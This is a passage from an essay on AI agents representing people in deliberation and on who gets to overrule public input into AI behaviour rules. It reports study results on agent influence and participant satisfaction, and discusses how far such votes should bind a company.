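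In 5,947 such discussions with simulated people, an agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later. The underlying model mattered too. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four kinds, and those based on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued logically or told personal stories made no significant difference, which partly eases Young's worry that calm argument gets a better hearing. But the things that did affect influence have nothing to do with the quality of a person's reasons. A modest participant who tells her agent to be brief and considerate will have less say than someone who tells his agent not to compromise.

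The researchers then had 746 Americans try three processes. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they argued directly with four AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a longer questionnaire, representation by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

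These results are encouraging for people who would otherwise have no say. They are weaker evidence about whether agents could replace a public discussion, because nobody in the study talked to another person. People also revised their own budgets somewhat less when an agent spoke for them, by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. The gap is small, but it concerns the part of discussion that Habermas valued most. The uncle's agent can report his view of disclosure faithfully and even make concessions for him, but he may learn nothing about why his niece disagrees. If the discussion relies on confidential information, he also cannot fully check whether the concessions were reasonable.

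Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. The organisers would still have to decide whom to represent, how long each agent may speak and which model to use. In this study they also fixed the topics and the four priorities, so a participant who thought none of the four deserved the money could not add a fifth.

### Who may overrule the public

In all these projects, someone other than the participants makes the final decision. OpenAI is fairly open about this. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the survey's disagreements into proposed changes, and after internal review the company adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The more authority a rule has within the Spec, the less likely the company is to change it in response to the public.

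Such a review is defensible, partly because participants judged single conversations and did not have to consider what would happen if a model behaved the same way with millions of people. A rule that seems harmless in one political conversation could allow manipulation on a large scale. Gabriel's warning about moral error also supports a review. Many past majorities accepted serious injustices, so he thought it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

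Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further and argue that such results should not bind anyone. In their view, there is no collective will that exists before it is measured. Every poll, score or summary depends on its designers' choices and gives at best a reasonable representation of what people want. They compare a good result to a compass, which helps a group find its direction but does not prescribe a route. The vote on the disclosure rule supports their view, since the same 100 people's votes favored different rules depending on how they were counted.

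If the vote is only advisory, however, the company decides, and it has commercial and legal interests in the answer. A hospital might prefer an assistant that always tells the patient because this is easier to defend in court. The vote would then be useful mainly if the company had to explain any departure from it. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, so they could not object that it had misread their views. It did publish the data it had collected, so outsiders can argue that it drew the wrong conclusions, but they have no vote on whether it should change them.
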